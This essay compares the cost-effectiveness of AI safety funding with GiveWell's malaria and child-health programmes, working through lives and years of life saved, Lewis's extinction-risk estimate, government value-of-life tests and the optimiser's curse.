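The $427 million covers all grants, including some for research, iron supplements and programmes that raise incomes, but the 86,000 lives come only from grants with reduced mortality as a primary outcome. Those grants therefore cost less per life than the $4,970 found by dividing the two figures. If they received 80% of the money, for example, the cost would be about $3,970 per life (own arithmetic). GiveWell's summary doesn't give the actual share.

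The cost of saving a life can also change with the amount of money spent. GiveWell (2021) wrote that it generally expected this cost to rise over time, and it now plans to give away much more. It expects its grants to exceed $1 billion in 2026 and aims to add at least $2.5 billion for malaria between 2027 and 2032. But governments cut foreign aid in 2025, and if other funders have become less likely to pay for nets, GiveWell's 32% reduction for Uganda may now be too large. Returns can diminish for both AI safety spending and health programmes, though GiveWell can measure some of the change for health programmes.

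### Counting years instead of lives

GiveWell's top charities mostly save young children, while an AI catastrophe would kill people of all ages. Someone who cares how much life each person loses should compare years of life saved rather than lives saved.

A calculation posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026 gives a saved child about 58 more years. Gregory Lewis's *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018) crudely estimates the average remaining life of the world's population at 32.5 years, by subtracting a mean age of 38 from a life expectancy of 70.5. This is probably too low, because people who have reached 38 have survived the dangers of childhood and will on average live past 70.5.

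American data suggest a higher number. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* puts the remaining years of life of the American population at 14.6 billion, or about 44 per person (own arithmetic). Americans live longer than most people but are older on average, so 44 is only a rough check.

If each child saved gains 58 years of life, the programme that saves a child for $4,500 costs about $78 per year of life. The table shows the cost per year of life for the reference estimate. These figures are our own calculations.

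| Mean death share | Cost per life saved | Cost per year, if people have 32.5 years left | Cost per year, if they have 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $375 | $12 | $9 |
| 50% | $750 | $23 | $17 |
| 20% | $1,875 | $58 | $43 |
| 10% | $3,750 | $115 | $85 |

AI safety's twelvefold advantage over the programme shrinks when we count years of life instead of lives. If the people AI safety saves have 32.5 years left on average, the advantage falls to 6.7 times if a catastrophe kills everyone and 3.4 times if it kills half of people. If they have 44 years left, it falls to 9.1 and 4.6 times. With either estimate of years left, if a catastrophe kills 10% of people, AI safety saves lives more cheaply than the programme but years of life less cheaply. The share of people a catastrophe must kill for AI safety to match the programme rises from 8% when counting lives to between 11% and 15% when counting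 years of life (own arithmetic).

A year of life may not be the right unit either. Some people think a death at 25 is worse than a death at six months, even though the baby loses more years. In its work on nets, GiveWell assigns 116 units of value to preventing the death of a child under five and 73 to preventing the death of someone older than that. With those weights, AI safety has a 7.6-fold advantage if everyone dies and a 3.8-fold advantage if half do (own arithmetic), close to the result for years of life.

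GiveWell used to value young children less. According to one forum commenter, in its 2016 model it valued saving a child under five at only seven years of healthy life. For someone who accepted that value and counted adults' years in full, switching from lives to years would make AI safety look better.

### Lewis's estimate for all extinction risks

Lewis asked whether reducing extinction risk is worthwhile for people who place no value on creating future generations. His calculation covers extinction from any cause. With 7.6 billion people alive in 2018 and an average of 32.5 years left to live, extinction would destroy 247 billion years of life.

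He assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly, or 1 in 10,000 each year. He also assumed that spending $1 billion a year would cut the risk by a hundredth of its value, a figure he adapted from work on biological threats. A year's spending therefore reduces that year's risk by about 1 in a million.

His simulation gave an average cost of $9,200 per year of life, with a range of $1,500 to $26,000. Using a single value for each of his assumptions gives a lower cost of about $4,050 per year, based on saving one millionth of 247 billion years, or 247,000 years (own arithmetic). The simulation's averaging may explain part of the difference, because cases where the money achieves very little have very high costs per year and raise the average a lot. A donor who wants to save the most years on average should instead divide the money by the average number of years saved, which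 gives a lower cost.

Lewis's average is about 120 times the $78 for the $4,500 programme, and the simpler calculation's $4,050 is about 50 times the $78, even though both assume that a catastrophe kills everyone. If catastrophes killed half of humanity, the $4,050 would become about $8,100 (own arithmetic).

Lewis and Lifland both assume that money can remove a hundredth of the risk, but Lifland puts the risk at 10%, ten times Lewis's figure. Lifland also thought the reduction would cost a total of $3 billion for the century, while Lewis's $1 billion a year comes to $100 billion, or 33 times as much.

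| Change to Lewis's inputs | Cost per year of life (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|
| None, with single values | $4,050 |
| Risk of 10% instead of 1% | $405 |
| $3 billion for the century instead of $100 billion | $120 |
| Both changes | $12 |

Neither change alone makes AI safety cheaper than the programme's $78, but both together make it much cheaper. The remaining differences, in population and years left per person, hardly matter.

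Lewis considered his inputs conservative by the standards of people who work on the far future. He concluded that reducing extinction risk was unlikely to be the best buy for someone who cares only about people alive today, and said we should be suspicious if it were. But he still thought it was good value compared with additional health spending in rich countries.

He also pointed out that the result depends on which people count. A strict near-termist counts only people alive now, but another view also counts future people who will exist whatever we do. On this view, someone who plants a bomb with a thousand-year timer harms the people it kills, so later catastrophes matter much more.

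### Whether AI makes saving a child worth less

Health charities also depend on what happens with AI. A child saved from malaria this year might die in an AI catastrophe a few years later, or AI might have ended malaria before the child caught it. The author of the 2026 forum calculation tried to allow for both. Let p be the probability of each possible future, and k the share of a donation's value that survives in it:

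share of value kept = p₁k₁ + p₂k₂ + p₃k₃

The author gave a 71.3% chance that AGI would not arrive during the period considered, in which case the donation would keep its full value. He or she gave a 28.5% chance that AGI would arrive and go well, leaving 10% of the value, and a 0.2% chance of catastrophe, leaving about 3%. Weighted by these probabilities, the donation keeps 74% of its value, which raises the cost per life from $4,000 to about $5,400.

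These inputs are unreliable. After a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety objected, the author published corrections in May 2026. The calculator had listed the group's estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe as 0.75%, but its 2022 estimate was 25%. The calculator had also cited a nonexistent January 2026 forecast of AGI's arrival; the group's forecast dates from January 2023. The author had used an AI model to help find sources and thought other numbers were probably wrong too. He or she now endorses the post only as a demonstration of what a set of sceptical assumptions implies.

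The formula is still useful, but almost all of the reduction in the example comes from futures where AI goes well, and for bed nets that part is mostly a mistake. A net protects a child for about two years, so AI could make it unnecessary only by ending malaria within that time. Ending malaria in 2033 wouldn't help a child who died of it in 2027, but a child saved by a net would be alive to benefit from whatever else AI provides.

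The risk of an AI catastrophe reduces the value of saving a child. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe ten years from now. A saved child who dies in it gains ten years of life instead of 58. If the catastrophe kills everyone, the donation keeps about 92% of its value, which raises the $4,500 cost to about $4,910. If it kills half, the donation keeps about 96% of its value and the cost rises to about $4,690. With a 50% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone, the cost would be about $7,700 (own arithmetic).

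If the catastrophe is ten years away, AI safety is also less valuable, because people with 32.5 years left today will have only about 22.5 left to save. At a 10% risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone, this reduction is larger than the discount on health charities, so AI safety's advantage per year of life falls from 6.7 times to about 5.1 times (own arithmetic). A donor who discounts health charities for AI risk should assume the same catastrophe date when valuing AI safety.

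### The test governments use

Governments apply a much easier test. When an American agency proposes a safety rule, it compares the cost with what citizens would pay to reduce their own risk of death. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million per life saved, with a range starting at about $7 million. A project can therefore pass this test even if it costs a thousand times as much per life saved as bed nets.

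Shulman and Thornley apply this test to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters together. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Since the population is no more than 9 billion, they assume each person would have at least a 5 in 9 (about 56%) chance of dying in one.

Shulman and Thornley project that a set of precautions would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and lower the chance of such a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting for a ten-year wait at 7% a year, which is well above the cost. They estimate that about 80% of the benefit, $517 billion, goes to Americans alive today, so the precautions would be worth funding even if only those people counted.

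At $400 billion, each American life saved costs about $2.2 million. Counting lives in the rest of the world lowers this to $80,000 per life, still 18 times as much as the $4,500 programme. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic, but that would still cost $16,000 per life (own arithmetic). Precautions can therefore be an excellent use of public money by the usual standard but a poor choice for a donor who could buy bed nets.

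The AI portion might do better. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, but they don't say how much of the risk reduction it would provide. To match the programme that saves a life for $4,500, that spending would have to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people by about 0.044 percentage points (own arithmetic).

They add Ord's 10% for AI to the other risks and get at least a 17% chance of a global catastrophe within a century. Ord's 10% includes disempowerment in which nobody dies, but their definition of a catastrophe requires 5 billion deaths. If only a fifth of Ord's AI catastrophes killed that many people, the total would be about 10% (own arithmetic). The lower total doesn't directly affect their cost-benefit test, which uses only the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, but a smaller risk may be harder to reduce by that amount.

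In Jones's model, an AI catastrophe kills everyone. He runs 10 million simulations, varying the effectiveness of spending, the value of life, and the risk of catastrophe, which ranges from 0 to 2%. On average, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk is 8.1% of a year's economic output. In a third of the simulations, the best amount is zero because the risk is too small or spending does too little to reduce it.

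Recommended spending in this model depends heavily on the death toll. In a rough version of the calculation, Jones finds that a 1% risk of death justifies spending about 40% of output, but a 0.5% risk justifies only about 10%. If a catastrophe gave each person a 50% chance of dying instead of killing everyone, a 1% chance of catastrophe would carry a 0.5% risk of death, and recommended spending would fall by about three quarters (own calculation).

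One commenter on Jones's work objected that his value of $10 million per life is about 2,000 times what GiveWell's charities need to save one. Another replied that Jones was writing for policymakers, who already use such values and answer to their own citizens. That is a good reason to use the government test for public spending, but not for a donor who is free to help anyone.

### How much weight better evidence deserves

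Suppose a donor's best estimate is that AI safety and bed nets save the same number of lives per dollar. Many people would choose the nets because the evidence for them is better. If the donor is indifferent to risk, that choice needs an explanation, because both options have the same expected benefit.

One explanation is the optimiser's curse. When a donor compares many uncertain estimates and picks the best-looking one, error is likely to have made it look better than it is. The exaggeration grows with the uncertainty, as Coverage Critic (2019) emphasises. *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification* argues for penalising uncertain estimates even if the donor doesn't mind risk, though its author no longer endorses all of the arguments. On this reasoning, when two estimates look equal, the less certain one is probably too high.

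GiveWell tries to correct for this by reducing individual inputs. It leaves the trial results for seasonal malaria medicine nearly unchanged and keeps 74% of the measured effect for vitamin A. It keeps only 13% of the increase in adult income that a trial attributed to treating children for intestinal worms, because nobody has replicated the result and it seems implausibly large.

No trial has tested Lifland's assumption that $3 billion removes a hundredth of the risk. If we kept only 13% of that effect, the reference estimate would rise from $375 to about $2,880 per life. It would rise to $5,770 if half of people died, which is more than the programme's $4,500 per life. With 32.5 years left per person, AI safety would cost more per year of life than the programme even if everyone died (own arithmetic).

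But Lifland had already allowed for some doubt when he chose that number, so applying GiveWell's discount for deworming as well might correct for the same doubt twice. Noah Haber, who won a prize in GiveWell's contest for criticism of its work, had proposed ranking programmes by a pessimistic estimate, such as the value that a programme has only a 20% chance of falling below. GiveWell raised the same objection to his proposal, replying that its inputs already reflect its doubts, so the rule would move its decisions further from what it believes.

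Haber's rule would also rule out most work on rare disasters. Rethink Priorities assumes by default that a large AI project has a 97.3% chance of having no effect, so the project scores zero at the 20% point no matter how many lives it would save if it succeeded. People accept a similarly high chance of no benefit when they buy fire extinguishers.

Another reply, from a forum commenter, is that the curse does little harm if the donor only wants to choose the best programme, not learn its true value, and if extremely good programmes are more common than extremely large errors. A programme whose estimate is ten times better than the rest is then more likely to really be much better. That may hold for health programmes with several trials behind them, but it is harder to believe for AI safety, where reasonable people's estimates of the effect of spending differ by a factor of 100.

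Better evidence also makes it easier to correct mistakes. If families stop using nets, surveys can reveal it and GiveWell can move the money, whereas an AI safety donor who sees no catastrophe can't tell whether the money prevented one. GiveWell's advantage is limited, though. It admits that for most inputs it will never learn whether its adjustments brought the estimate closer to the truth, and that it hasn't checked its past predictions about nets enough.

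In earlier guidance, GiveWell gave more weight to track record and strength of evidence when differences in estimated cost-effectiveness were not large. If an AI catastrophe kills half of people, AI safety's lead per year of life is 3.4 times, and whether that would count as large is debatable. GiveWell's range for nets in Uganda is slightly wider than that.

GiveWell sometimes funds programmes that are less well tested than others it could support. In 2025, 71% of the money it directed went to programmes other than its top charities. GiveWell attributes this to those charities' funding needs that year, not to a lower opinion of them. In late 2026 it began recommending its All Grants Fund to donors. The fund can support newer and less proven programmes, and GiveWell believes it is the highest-impact use of additional money overall, although it is often less certain about the individual grants.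 A donor who accepts that reasoning can't dismiss AI safety just because its evidence is weaker, but would then need to compare AI safety with a fund that GiveWell expects to do more good per dollar than the top charities in the benchmark.
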